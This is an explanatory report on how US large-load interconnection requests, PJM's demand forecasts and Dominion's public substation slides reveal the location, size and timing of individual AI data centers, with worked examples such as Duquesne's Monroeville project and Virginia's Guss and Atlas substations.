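# What large-load interconnection requests and grid forecasts reveal about individual AI data centers

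## How a data center asks for grid power and what records this leaves

A large-load interconnection request is an application from a single big electricity customer for a new or bigger connection to the power grid. Factories have filed a few at a time for decades, but data centers now file most of them. In the United States, the customer applies to the local utility, which owns the wires and studies how the new demand would affect the rest of the network before building a connection. The threshold for "large" varies. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, sets it at 75 megawatts for a single site. FERC, the federal energy regulator, has suggested 50 megawatts in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026).

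A utility and a grid operator are usually different bodies. Dominion Energy, for example, is the utility for northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. PJM is the grid operator that runs and plans the transmission network across all or part of thirteen states, including Virginia. Grid operators also forecast how much power their regions will need, and planned data centers now drive most of the growth in those forecasts. According to ERCOT (2026), large customers in Texas had requested more than 438,000 megawatts by mid-2026, about five times the Texas grid's record demand, and nearly 90% of the requests came from data centers, though many of the proposed projects will never be built.

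### Requested capacity and demand

A megawatt measures how fast a site uses electricity. ERCOT estimates that 75 megawatts can power 18,750 homes at peak hours, so a 1,000-megawatt campus needs as much power as 250,000 homes.

Suppose a developer plans a campus of three buildings and asks the utility for 300 megawatts. This requested capacity is the most the site may draw, and the wires and transformers must be able to carry it. In the first year only one building is open, and the site draws 60 megawatts. Four years later all three are running, and the site draws 210 megawatts on the busiest day of the year. That peak is below the request because the developer wanted some margin and the machines never all run at full power at the same time. All three figures are correct, and a newspaper could report any of them as the campus's size. The ratio of expected peak demand to requested capacity,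 here 70%, is the utilization rate.

Cooling and power equipment also use some of the 210 megawatts. The computing equipment would get between 150 and 175 megawatts by the default figures in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that research group builds its public database of AI data centers.

### From inquiry to full load

The US has no standard national procedure for requesting grid power. *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (Thomas and Matevosyan, 2026) found a complete process at only a minority of US utilities and used those processes to outline seven phases. The steps below roughly follow Dominion's order. Each step leaves a record, but most of these records stay private.

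| Step | Who holds the record | What it contains | What the public normally sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Developer and utility | Candidate site, approximate size | Nothing |
| Large-load request | Utility, often the grid operator too | Exact site, megawatts, voltage, in-service date, ramp schedule | Totals for all customers |
| System impact study | Utility; in New York, the grid operator | Effects on the grid, necessary upgrades | Varies by region |
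| Construction commitment | Developer and utility | Reserved capacity, deposits, liability for costs | Totals, if the utility gives them |
| Substation and line work | Utility, grid operator, sometimes the state regulator | Substation name, county, voltage, often megawatts | Most of it, usually without the customer's name |
| Electric service agreement | Customer and utility | Contracted capacity, collateral, price schedule | Totals, if the utility gives them |
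| First power | Customer and utility; in Texas, the grid operator too | Approval and date | In Texas, a monthly total |
| Ramp to full load | Utility and customer | Meter readings | Nothing about a single site |

A developer, who may not yet own the land, makes an inquiry to find out whether a site can get power at all. The inquiry commits neither the developer nor the utility to anything. On *Data Center Requests*, a page for prospective customers, Dominion Energy offers to check the lines and substations near a site, provide a preliminary power plan and, if the customer needs one, write a letter confirming that it will serve the site.

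The formal request is much more specific, giving the location, the size in megawatts, the voltage and the desired in-service date, as RMI's *Understanding Large Load Interconnection* explains. Dominion, which calls this a delivery point request, also wants a site plan and a ramp schedule, which shows how the site's demand will grow over time. The utility and the customer typically sign a non-disclosure agreement at this stage. Where there is a separate grid operator, it has often learned of the project only when the utility needed transmission upgrades, according to Thomas and Matevosyan. In Texas, the utility must now notify the grid operator, ERCOT, of each request, and ERCOT gives the project its own identifying number, according to ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025). The file also records the type of load, and a developer who swaps a data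 center for a hydrogen plant may have to go through the studies again.

Most public information about these requests comes as totals. In November 2025, Virginia's utility regulator directed Dominion to explain how it manages its queue. Dominion answered that data centers had requested about 70,000 megawatts, nearly three times the utility's record load, as JoJack (2026) reported in *Virginia Business*. Ghosh (2026), a Dominion engineer, wrote in *Large Load Forecasting for Operational Outage Scheduling* that the utility receives about ten new requests a month, totaling 2,000 to 3,000 megawatts. The average request is therefore for 200 to 300 megawatts, but these figures can't be used to locate any individual project.

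The next step is the system impact study, in which engineers model what the new load would do to the grid. Dominion's data center director, Blackwell (2026), described the company's process in a letter to PJM. A customer who controls a site and has an engineered plan for it signs an engineering letter of authorization and pays a $250,000 deposit. Dominion then spends 9 to 12 months working out what it must build, when it could deliver power and what the work would cost. The customer can still withdraw at the end. In New York, the grid operator issues the impact study (National Grid, *New York Large Load Transmission Interconnections*), and the utility then does a more detailed study of the equipment. In Texas, the utility does the impact study and ERCOT reviews it. Customers there may attend the opening meeting, but they have to leave when the engineers discuss confidential information.

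A study may approve less capacity than the customer requested. ERCOT, for example, has begun to study projects in batches, and it may grant a project all of its requested capacity, part of it, or none until a later round. After the study, the original request may overstate the capacity that the grid operator granted.

Customers commit serious money at the construction stage. After the study, a Dominion customer has 90 days to ask for a construction letter of authorization and another 90 to sign it, or Dominion cancels the project. By signing, the customer promises to repay Dominion's spending if it pulls out, to put down deposits for equipment with long delivery times, and to sign a service contract before the power comes on. In return, Dominion reserves capacity. It counts these projects as firm load and leaves out those that have only an engineering letter. A signed construction letter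 is therefore far better evidence of intent to build than a request is, but outsiders rarely see one.

Substation work is harder to keep private. Dominion expects most sites above 50 megawatts to need a new substation and an extension of its transmission lines. In PJM's region, the utility plans such work itself as a "supplemental project" and presents it at meetings where other parties can comment, as FERC describes. *Dominion 2026 Submission of Supplemental Projects for Inclusion in the Local Plan* (Dominion Energy, 2026) includes a 230-kilovolt connection called Alto for "a data center customer" in Stafford County, Virginia. Dominion presented the need for it in December 2023 and its solution in October 2025. A public record naming the county and substation can therefore appear years before the power is delivered. Some projects also need approval from the state regulator, which opens its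 own case file.

Grid work often determines when a data center can get power. According to Thomas and Matevosyan, a new data center takes two to three years, while major transmission lines take about ten, most of it for planning and permits. Dominion's customers typically wait three years between the order for long-lead equipment and first power. Once the infrastructure is ready, the customer signs an electric service agreement, which Dominion requires before it installs a meter. The agreement sets the contracted capacity, the collateral and the price schedule.

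A new data center draws little power at first. Dominion often supplies a site through a temporary arrangement, enough for testing and the first machines, while the utility finishes the permanent one. In Texas, ERCOT must approve a large load before it first takes power, and it publishes a monthly total of the large loads it has observed taking power at some point since 2022. In November 2025 the total was 5,302 megawatts, about 2% of all the load in ERCOT's interconnection process.

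After that the site fills up over months or years, and the utility's meter data is the best record of this. Ghosh and colleagues at Dominion sorted transformers by the shape of their load. In summer, the load at big single-company data centers was flat, with less than a fifth of the daily swing of ordinary homes and shops. Data centers shared by many tenants had irregular spikes, often in the afternoon. In winter the two kinds looked nearly the same. Meter data can help a utility guess which kind it is serving, at least in the warm months. The public does not get these readings for named sites.

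By July 2025, Dominion's data center customers had signed contracts of all three kinds for 47 gigawatts of capacity. Their combined demand at the 2025 peak was 4 gigawatts, and the company forecasts 16.6 by 2046. Blackwell attributes the gap between 47 and 16.6 to the difference between capacity and demand. That seems only partly right, since 30.1 of the 47 gigawatts are under engineering letters, which customers are free to drop. It is fairer to compare the 9.8 gigawatts under electric service agreements with the 4 gigawatts of demand, though some of the sites were probably still filling up.

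### What an outsider wants to know

People concerned with AI oversight are interested in these records because the largest training runs, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model, need unusually large sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares the power consumption of such facilities to that of small cities. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds power monitoring in five. A utility can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but the paper notes that a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill can produce the same load, and that an outside inspector would need the utility's cooperation to see it.

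There are five things to ask of any grid record about a data center:

1. Where is the site? A request gives the exact plot. A supplemental project may give only a county and the name of a substation.
2. How large is it? The answer depends on whether the megawatts are requested capacity, capacity the utility has granted, or demand.
3. When will it run? An in-service date marks the start of service at the earliest. Only the ramp schedule covers full use, and it is still a plan.
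4. Who owns it, and who uses it? The applicant may be a developer who will rent the buildings to a cloud company, which may in turn rent the machines to an AI company. Epoch AI notes that the arrangement at any given site is often secret.
5. What is it doing? The same chips can train a model or run a finished one for users. None of the application contents that RMI, Dominion and ERCOT list includes the computing job.

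Confirming a known site is easier than finding an unknown one. Someone who already has an address and a company name can look for a nearby substation, compare the megawatts and dates in the utility's plans with the company's announcements, and check both against satellite images. Epoch AI had six sources on power capacity for the OpenAI campus in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

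A grid record that mentions only an unnamed customer in Stafford County leaves a large area to search for an unknown site. Epoch AI mostly finds candidate sites through news reports, company announcements, other databases and satellite images, then turns to permits and company documents. It first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from a *New York Times* report. It then searched images of Madison County, found freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Some of the remainder is missing because the database favors large, recent sites and is still mostly American, not because it is hidden.

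## PJM's forecast: named customers go in and zonal totals come out

Every January, PJM publishes a 20-year forecast of its region's electricity demand. PJM (2026) expects the summer peak to reach 222,106 megawatts in 2036, about 42% more than in 2026. PJM uses this forecast to plan transmission lines and buy generating capacity, so a large error in either direction is expensive.

PJM produces most of the forecast with a statistical model fitted to past demand, weather, economic data and estimates of the equipment in homes and businesses. None of these inputs covers a data center that exists only as an application to a utility. PJM therefore asks utilities about large new customers every year and adds the megawatts separately, as a large-load adjustment. According to PJM's *2026 Long-Term Load Forecast Supplement* (2026), Dominion's zone has had an adjustment in some form since the 2014 forecast.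 In the 2026 forecast, fourteen zones had one for data centers.

PJM depends on the utilities here because it has had no queue of its own for large loads (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests*, 2026). In November 2026 it proposed studying large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). The adjustment file is the closest thing PJM has to a list of planned data centers, but the public sees only totals from it.

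### From July to January

PJM starts the cycle in July by asking utilities for their adjustments. For the 2026 forecast, it asked on July 1, 2025, and utilities had until September 5 to answer, according to a schedule in Duquesne Light's *Response to TUS Data Requests* (2026). On September 16, the utilities presented their requests to PJM's Load Analysis Subcommittee, whose meetings are open. PJM evaluated the requests in the autumn, showed its preliminary decisions on November 24 and published the forecast on January 14, 2026.

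A developer who signs a contract in October has to wait for the next year's forecast. By the time PJM replaces a forecast, the project data in it are about sixteen months old.

Utilities also decide which projects to submit. Duquesne Light, the utility for Pittsburgh, includes a project only after it has completed its initial studies and appeared at a public planning meeting. By then the developer has paid for the studies, shown that it controls the property and learned what the connection will cost. Other utilities use different thresholds. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents that state's utility customers, complained that standards varied widely and that even the more rigorous utilities had not disclosed critical details of their thresholds. A zone's total can therefore be low because its utility applies a strict threshold, even if many projects are planned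 there.

### What a utility submits and what PJM publishes

For the 2027 forecast, PJM asked utilities for much more detail than before. *Updated Large Load Adjustment Request Template*, by PJM forecaster Mooney (2026), lists every field of the new form. Utilities fill in one sheet for existing customers and another for planned ones, then upload the file through a secure account.

| What the utility reports for each planned customer | What the published forecast contains |
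|---|---|
| Name of the customer or facility owner | No names |
| Physical site | The zone |
| Contract status | Firm and non-firm megawatts for the zone, as a chart |
| Progress with permits, and any opposition | Nothing |
| In-service year and month | Nothing for a single project |
| Total capacity | Nothing for a single project |
| Demand in the first month, maximum demand and its date | Megawatts for the zone, by month and year |
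| Probability that the project will materialize | Nothing for a single project |
| Number and megawatts of the related supplemental project | Nothing |

The form also covers deposits, exit fees, contract length, and whether a data center belongs to a campus. For an existing customer, the utility reports demand in the first month of operation and in the most recent month. PJM will therefore have a site's owner, address, capacity and current demand in one row, a combination the public lacks for any named site.

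The form still has no field for the tenant or for whether the site is used for training or inference. An inspector with the whole file could learn a site's location, size, schedule and owner, but not necessarily its tenant.

PJM wants utilities to update the same file next year, marking additions, delays and cancellations. If they do, PJM can track each project from year to year and see how often in-service dates slip. It has also revised *Manual 19* (2026), its forecasting rulebook, to provide for an equivalent to a non-disclosure agreement, presumably so that utilities can share customers' names.

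PJM's *Load Forecast Development Process* web page offers spreadsheets of the accepted adjustments, hourly forecasts for every zone and the utilities' explanations of their requests. After the September meeting, PJM also posts a spreadsheet of what the utilities requested. But a zone can be enormous. AEP's includes Kentucky Power, Indiana Michigan Power and several other utilities. PJM takes the zone's weather from five stations, and the two farthest apart are in Fort Wayne, Indiana, and Roanoke, Virginia. A thousand megawatts of new load in the AEP zone could be almost anywhere between those two cities.

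### How PJM discounts the requests

The load that PJM publishes is usually well below what customers requested. *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025) describes, utility by utility, the filters that reduce the requests.

PJM first sorts projects by commitment. A project is firm if it has an electric service obligation or a construction commitment, and non-firm otherwise. PJM defines an electric service obligation as a customer's binding commitment to build and operate facilities that will use the power, and to pay for it. A construction commitment is the utility's legal obligation to build the necessary transmission equipment, but an entry in the utility's capital plan may be enough to meet PJM's definition. "Firm" therefore doesn't always mean that the customer has promised to pay. Only firm projects may affect PJM's capacity auctions, in which it buys commitments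 from power plants to be available in future years.

PJM applies the next two filters to each site. It assumes that a data center takes at least 36 months to go from first power to full demand, even if the customer plans to fill it faster. It also assumes that the site will peak at 70% of its requested capacity unless the utility can justify a different figure.

PJM then reduces non-firm projects far more, counting them as zero in every year before 2030. From 2030 on, it cuts them by half, and in most zones it reduces them again so that the regional total fits national projections. PJM had about 40% of the country's data centers in 2025. Using its own submissions and published forecasts from consultancies such as McKinsey and Deloitte, it concluded that its region could plausibly add up to about 30,000 megawatts between 2025 and 2030. The non-firm requests far exceeded that. Mooney's slides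 don't include a number for the final scaling factor.

PJM made many exceptions. It accepted AEP's total for non-firm requests because AEP had already discounted them by more than half, and it accepted a higher utilization rate because AEP had historical data to support it. Old Dominion Electric Cooperative also got a higher rate, about 73%. Dominion uses its own models of utilization and ramp rates, which PJM checked against past demand. PJM treated Dominion's whole forecast as firm because it was no larger than the capacity Dominion's customers had already committed to. PJM rejected some requests altogether, including one for an electric vehicle battery plant in Illinois, because its economic data already covered manufacturing growth.

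The 50% cut is reasonable for a region with hundreds of proposals, only some of which will go ahead, but it makes little sense for a single site. Suppose a non-firm campus requests 1,000 megawatts. PJM's rules count this as 350 megawatts before national scaling. The campus will draw about 700 megawatts if the developer builds all of it, and nothing if the developer cancels the project. The forecast figure is an average of possible outcomes, and the site's actual load may never be close to it.

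### Working backward from a zonal total

For most utilities, the rules amount to a short formula for each project in a given year:

accepted demand = requested capacity × utilization rate × share of the ramp completed × status factor

The status factor is 1 for a firm project. For a non-firm project, it is 0 before 2030 and 0.5 afterward, not counting national scaling. PJM adds the results for all projects in a zone. The table shows four situations that produce the same total.

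| What is in the zone | Calculation | Accepted demand |
|---|---|---|
| One firm project of 500 MW, fully ramped | 500 × 0.7 × 1 × 1 | 350 MW |
| One non-firm project of 1,000 MW, fully ramped, after 2030 | 1,000 × 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 | 350 MW |
| One firm project of 1,500 MW, a third of the way up its ramp | 1,500 × 0.7 × 1/3 × 1 | 350 MW |
| Two firm projects of 250 MW each, fully ramped | 2 × (250 × 0.7 × 1 × 1) | 350 MW |

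The 350-megawatt figure alone doesn't show which of these cases produced it. PJM's charts of firm and non-firm load would show whether it was the 1,000-megawatt project. Totals for later years would identify the 1,500-megawatt project, because its load rises to 1,050 megawatts. No published figure would distinguish one 500-megawatt site from two 250-megawatt sites. In a zone with a dozen projects, each with its own start date, ramp and utilization rate, many combinations fit the same series of totals, and an unknown scaling factor allows even more.

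PJM publishes two tables of large-load figures, B-9 and B-9b, which are easy to confuse. PJM (2026) explained how it computes B-9 in a presentation of the forecast. Where a zone already has data centers and the utility supplies their past demand, PJM makes two forecasts. For the first, it removes that demand from the history before running its model, then adds back the full accepted total. For the second, it runs the model with the data centers left in. Table B-9 shows the difference between the two forecasts, which is the growth the model would have missed. In a zone like Dominion's, this is less than the data centers' total demand. PJM uses Table B-9b for comparisons with actual demand.

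### Duquesne: a zone with one project

These obstacles mostly disappear when a zone has a single project. Duquesne Light's zone had only one in the 2026 forecast, as the utility's slides confirm.

In September 2025, Duquesne Light (2025) asked PJM to adjust its forecast for "a single customer." The site would start at 75 megawatts in January 2029 and reach 250 by January 2030, in three steps. Duquesne applied PJM's default probability of 50%, which reduced the adjustment to 75 megawatts at the end of 2029 and 125 from 2030 on. It said that the adjustment matched the most mature request in its process, and that no large loads were under construction in the zone.

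PJM cut the request further. It classed the project as non-firm, which removed it from the forecast for 2029, and replaced the twelve-month ramp with one of at least three years. It also applied the 70% utilization rate, which Duquesne had not done. PJM does not mention national scaling in its notes on this zone, so the accepted figure at full ramp should be 250 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 87.5 megawatts, just over a third of the data center's size.

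Duquesne's request also contains a reference number, DLC-2024-003. The same number appears in the utility's slides on supplemental projects from a week earlier, in which Duquesne Light (2025) describes a customer in Monroeville, Pennsylvania, who wants up to 250 megawatts "as soon as possible." To serve the customer, the utility proposes a new substation called McGinley, connected to two existing 138-kilovolt lines. The project would cost $46.3 million and be ready in January 2029. Duquesne first presented the need for it in October 2024, fifteen months before the forecast came out.

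Those slides do not name the customer or describe it as a data center, but PJM's forecast lists growth in data center load as the reason for Duquesne's adjustment. Together, the documents point to a planned data center of up to 250 megawatts in Monroeville, near a named substation. They do not identify the owner, the tenant or what the machines would be used for. The project was still non-firm, so the documents are good evidence of a plan but much weaker evidence that anyone will build it.

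Outsiders can link the zonal total to Monroeville only because Duquesne published the reference number and had one project to report. Without that number, they would know little more than that Duquesne expected some data center demand in its zone after 2030. Once a second project enters the adjustment, the zonal total will no longer describe Monroeville alone. Duquesne's written explanation mentions eight applications totaling more than 3,000 megawatts, and in August 2026 Duquesne Light (2026) presented the need for another data center connection, in Midland.

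Duquesne Light (2024) made an earlier request in October 2024, asking PJM to add 20 megawatts for a construction project, although PJM later described 2026 as the first year the zone had submitted an adjustment. PJM may be counting only adjustments it accepted.

Utilities don't always disclose this much. When the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission asked about load forecasts, Duquesne filed its answers as confidential in January 2026. In an April letter, included in its *Electric Load Forecast Accountability* (2026), the commission told Duquesne that it had to also file a redacted public version. Duquesne filed a public response within days.

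### Requests for 2030 and results for 2025

PJM's comparison of requested and accepted demand for 2030 is a bar chart in Mooney's 2025 slides, with a pair of bars for each zone but no megawatt figures. Readers can see roughly how much PJM cut, but they can't check the cut for a particular utility.

In May, PJM (2026) used Table B-9b to publish each zone's share of the accepted total in its first accuracy report on these adjustments. Dominion's zone has 35.8% of the large-load demand forecast for July 2030, AEP 22.3%, ComEd in northern Illinois 13.3%, PPL in Pennsylvania 12.9% and Duquesne 0.1%. Dominion had 68.1% of actual large-load demand in July 2025, so PJM expects the growth to spread considerably across other zones.

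The zones' percentage shares can be converted roughly to megawatts. The zones with published readings drew about 8,200 megawatts in July 2025. If PJM's region added 30,000 megawatts, the most PJM considered plausible, the 2030 total would be about 38,000. Dominion's zone would have about 13,700 of that and AEP's about 8,500. These are upper estimates. Duquesne's 0.1% would be about 38 megawatts, which is about right for a site halfway through its ramp to 87.5 megawatts.

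The accuracy report also compares PJM's forecast for July 2025 with the peaks that utilities later reported.

| Zone | Forecast, July 2025 | Actual peak | Actual compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion | 4,970 MW | 5,563 MW | 12% higher |
| AEP | 1,761 MW | 1,726 MW | 2% lower |
| ComEd | 546 MW | 623 MW | 14% higher |
| PSEG (New Jersey) | 289 MW | 255 MW | 12% lower |

The figure for the Dominion zone is higher than the 4 gigawatts Blackwell gave for the company's own data center customers because the zone also includes electric cooperatives that serve data centers.

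Across the four zones, actual demand was 8% above PJM's forecast, although utilities are often accused of inflating data center demand. PJM had published that forecast only six months earlier, when the data centers were already running or nearly finished, so the result is very little evidence of how accurate its forecast for 2030 will be. The result doesn't test the current filters either, since PJM introduced its firm and non-firm labels a year later. *Data Center Accuracy Report* (Boyd, 2026) adds that the earlier forecasts may include some loads other than data centers. PJM plans to repeat the comparison every May, so the 2027 report should be the first to test the new rules.

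A forecast could match a zone's total load exactly and still be far off for individual sites. If one campus opens a year late and another draws twice the power its developer expected, the errors may cancel out in the total.

In the accuracy report, PJM published its July 2025 forecast for Baltimore Gas & Electric's zone, 12 megawatts, but withheld the actual peak because it belonged to a single large customer. PJM evidently accepts that a zonal total can expose an individual site, but the Duquesne case shows that it doesn't protect forecasts the way it protects meter readings.

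### The 2027 forecast

PJM changed the process for the next forecast after complaints like Maryland's. Its board called for state review of the adjustments, action on duplicate requests, more review by outside experts and greater transparency (Bobbio, 2026, *Third-Party Review Of Large Load Adjustments*). The cycle still followed the same basic steps, according to Mooney (2026) in *Large Load Adjustment Request Timeline*. Utilities had to submit the longer form by September 4, and twelve presented their requests on September 29.

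Before submitting, each utility had to give its state regulator a chance to comment. It also had to ask its large customers whether they had filed duplicate requests elsewhere. The answers depend on the customers' candor, and even a candid developer may not know that its prospective tenant is talking to a rival developer in another zone.

PJM also hired a consultancy, Charles River Associates (CRA), to independently forecast data center demand from 2027 to 2047. CRA combines two estimates, according to *LAS Meeting*, an August presentation to PJM's subcommittee (Stover and Patria, 2026).

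For the first estimate, CRA projects national demand for AI training, AI inference and other computing, then limits it by the supply of power, chips and materials. If a shortage prevents some growth in one year, CRA applies the next year's growth rate to the lower figure. For example, if customers want 25 gigawatts but the country can supply only 20, and demand grows 10% a year, the next year's figure is 22 gigawatts, not 27.5. CRA assumes that some of the unmet demand disappears through better efficiency or slower adoption. The early version of the model gave PJM 35% of the North American market, below the 40% that PJM had used for the national total a year earlier.

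The second estimate starts with individual projects. CRA compares the utilities' submissions with commercial databases and scores each site on its location and the developer's readiness to build. It tries to distinguish true duplicates from multiple sites that a developer is keeping open as options. This is a stronger check than asking customers because CRA can compare projects across all of PJM's utilities, though it still has to judge what each developer intends.

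CRA then reconciles the national estimate, which sets the total, with the project list, which determines where and when the demand appears. If the listed projects exceed the total, CRA may delay a project, move it, slow its ramp, assume it will generate its own power or drop it. If they fall short in the later years, CRA adds "generic projects." A zonal total can therefore include megawatts that belong to no actual site, which makes it even less useful for finding individual data centers.

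CRA distinguishes between training and inference without using data from the sites. For training, it multiplies the expected number of notable models by the computation each one needs, then works out how many chips and how much power this would take. In the August version, before any limits on supply, power demand for training grows by 10% a year until 2032 and then falls by 2% a year because CRA expects developers to run out of public data and turn to smaller models. That is a debatable prediction about the AI industry. The hourly profiles that CRA plans to produce by zone and type of work will also rest on assumptions about how such sites behave.

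CRA had planned to deliver its final results on October 14. The meeting pages of PJM's Load Analysis Subcommittee instead list its forecast review for November 2 and November 24. PJM had said it would settle the adjustments in November. The 2027 forecast is due in January.

In early November, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that PJM's utilities had already lowered their large-load forecasts. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts from a planned last-resort power purchase, down from an initial target of 6,800. A drop in a zone's forecast doesn't show which projects changed, or whether their developers canceled them, postponed them or failed to sign a contract in time.

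## Virginia: substations for unnamed data centers, with places, megawatts and dates

PJM's forecast combines every data center in Dominion's zone into one total, but Dominion publishes details about individual sites. Before it builds a substation for a data center, it describes the project at a public meeting. Its slides usually give the county, the size of the connection and the date the customer wants power, but they don't name the customer.

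### How a request becomes a public slide

A substation for a single customer is normally a supplemental project. According to *Attachment M-3 Process* (Spatafore and Bensala, 2026), PJM hosts the planning meetings for such projects, posts the slides and checks that the design won't harm the rest of the grid, but the utility decides what to build.

A 2018 FERC order, quoted in the PJM Transmission Owners' *Guidelines for Attachment M-3 Process*, describes separate meetings for assumptions, needs and solutions. The utility first explains its planning criteria at the assumptions meeting. Each project then comes up at least twice. At the need meeting, Dominion describes what the customer has asked for. At the solution meeting, which may be years later, it presents a design, a cost and a date. Outsiders can therefore learn of a request before they see any design for it. Other parties have ten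 days to comment after each meeting. Once the design has passed PJM's check, the utility adds the project to its local plan, which goes to PJM's board for inclusion in the regional transmission plan.

Dominion presented the need for Allen Creek, a substation for a data center in Mecklenburg County, in October 2023 and the solution in July 2024, then included the project in its *Dominion Local Plan* (2025). Anyone following the meetings could have learned of the site 26 months before December 30, 2025, the date the customer requested.

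The local plans are consistent enough to compile into lists. The Union of Concerned Scientists reviewed local plans in seven states to show how utilities spread the cost of these connections across all their customers. It found projects that served a single large customer, often a data center, and made a table of those approved in Virginia in 2024.

### The Guss slide, line by line

Dominion Energy's *Dominion Supplemental Projects* (2026), a set of slides for a meeting on March 10, 2026, begins with a new connection called Guss.

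| On the slide | What it means |
|---|---|
| Need number DOM-2026-0010 | Dominion's reference number, which stays with the project at later meetings |
| Need meeting, 03/10/2026 | The first public stage, with no design or cost yet |
| Project driver: customer service | The reason is new load, as opposed to an aging line, for example |
| "REC has submitted a DP request" | Rappahannock Electric Cooperative has applied for a delivery point, Dominion's term for a grid connection |
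| Guss, 230 kV | The name and voltage of the connection |
| A data center customer in Louisa County | The county and the type of customer |
| Total expected capacity of 259.6 MW | The size of the connection at full build-out |
| Requested in-service date of 12/31/2032 | When the customer wants service to begin |
| Map | The general area, without a street address |

The slide is most useful for locating the site and estimating its size. The county and map narrow the search to a fairly small area, especially since a 230-kilovolt substation has to connect to a transmission line. At PJM's default utilization rate of 70%, the site would peak at about 182 megawatts.

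The date is only a request. The applicant is a cooperative that will resell the power, so the slide doesn't identify the data center's owner or tenant. It describes the load only as a data center, which could be used for AI training, AI inference, ordinary cloud storage or a mixture.

### Requested dates and projected dates

Slayden Creek, in the same set of slides, shows that a requested date can be a poor guide to when power will be available. A data center customer in Ashland, north of Richmond, wanted 300 megawatts from January 1, 2026. Dominion presented the need in February 2024 but did not present a solution until March 2026, ten weeks after the requested date. It now projects an in-service date of December 1, 2029, almost four years later than the customer requested.

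For Slayden Creek, Dominion plans to cut an existing line, extend it about half a mile to the site and build a substation, at a total cost of $26 million. Dominion doesn't explain the delay in its slides, but the length of the new line is unlikely to be the main reason. In the same presentation, Dominion proposes to rebuild about 19 miles of line for a connection called Wesbey Drive, at a cost of $115 million, and expects to finish nine months before Slayden Creek. Slayden Creek's status was still "planning" in March, so its 2029 date could also change.

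The Guss customer asked for power almost seven years in advance. This may reflect the wait for a connection more than the developer's plans. According to Ghosh, Dominion has already assigned projected connection dates through 2031 to about 25 gigawatts of requests, so a customer who applies now might reasonably ask for 2032.

Dominion also revises projects after they enter the local plan. It added Atlas, a substation for a data center complex in Gainesville, to the plan in February 2024. Dominion Energy's *Dominion Supplemental Projects* (2026) for the August 4 meeting shows that the projected date moved only two months, from April to June 2028, but the estimated cost rose from $10.0 million to $52.9 million.

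The higher cost comes with a larger and more robust design. Atlas was to have four circuit breakers, with room for six, and will now have nine. Dominion will also bring in a line that doesn't pass through Gemini, the neighboring substation. If both substations depended on the same pair of lines, losing them would eventually cut off 300 megawatts at once, which Dominion's planning criteria don't allow.

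The slide gives Atlas a total load "in excess of 100 MW", with 70 megawatts in its first summer. The planning violation is a better clue to the size of the load, because it implies that Atlas and Gemini together should eventually reach about 300 megawatts or more. It doesn't show how much of that belongs to Atlas, or whether both substations serve the same customer.

### Whether the ramp has disappeared

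Dominion used to publish part of each site's ramp schedule. Dominion Energy's *Dominion Supplemental Projects* (2024), for that year's July meeting, includes Letterkenny, a substation for a data center in Henrico County with a requested date of December 31, 2026. The slide shows a projected load of 75 megawatts in the first summer and 300 megawatts in 2029. This ramp is slightly faster than the 36-month minimum in PJM's forecast.

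More recent requests usually come with a single figure, as in Dominion Energy's *Dominion Supplemental Projects* (2025) for the November meeting.

| Substation and county | Need presented | Total size | Initial summer load | Summer load in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letterkenny, Henrico | July 2024 | Over 100 MW | 75 MW | 300 MW |
| Thicket, Henrico | July 2024 | Over 100 MW | 123 MW | 255 MW |
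| Pegasus, Prince William | July 2024 | Over 100 MW | 22.8 MW | 87 MW |
| Garnet, Chesterfield | November 2025 | 300 MW | Not given | Not given |
| Emy, Spotsylvania | November 2025 | 212 MW | Not given | Not given |
| Guss, Louisa | March 2026 | 259.6 MW | Not given | Not given |

The change seems to depend mainly on when the request entered the process. Atlas, which has a 2023 reference number, still had its seasonal load table in August 2026. In September 2026, Dominion showed older requests with ramps alongside 2025 requests without them. Slayden Creek is an exception, because its need dates from February 2024 but the March 2026 slides give only its total.

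Dominion doesn't explain why it stopped including the table. A new slide template is a more likely reason than an attempt to hide data centers' plans in particular, because the November 2025 slides also give a single figure for Powell Creek, a mixed-use development that Dominion says is not a data center.

The new slides are better for estimating a site's final size because they show the size of the connection requested. The old slides listed a total load such as "Over 100 MW", which could mean 110 megawatts or 300. They also gave a projected load for 2029, which shows how quickly a site would start, but the site may still be filling up that year. Demeter, a proposed substation in Prince William County, had a total load of more than 100 megawatts but a projected load of only 17.8 megawatts in 2029.

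Ramp schedules still appear in some state records. To build certain transmission lines, a utility needs approval from the State Corporation Commission, Virginia's utility regulator, and must show why they are necessary. The commission's *Final Order* (2025) on the Hornbaker project in Prince William County gives one unnamed data center customer's forecast demand as zero megawatts in 2026, 78.4 in 2027 and 300 at full build-out.

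Dominion expects the Hornbaker lines and switching station to enter service in June 2029, two years after the customer's forecast load reaches 78.4 megawatts. The customer will need another source of power until then or will have to start later.

### Trying to identify the customers

Three of these substations are good tests of how much an outsider can learn from state and local records. Those records do not confirm the customer at any of the three.

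Of these substations, Atlas comes closest to being identified, because the records show its site, though not the company behind it. Dominion's slide places it in Gainesville. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Order for Notice and Hearing* (2024), from an earlier case about nearby power lines, describes the lines' route almost street by street and puts the Atlas and Gemini sites beside the existing Heathcote Substation, close to US Route 29. Someone with a county land map could find the plot from this description. But the order refers only to "a data center customer," and the same line project serves two switching stations on other land where developers plan data centers.

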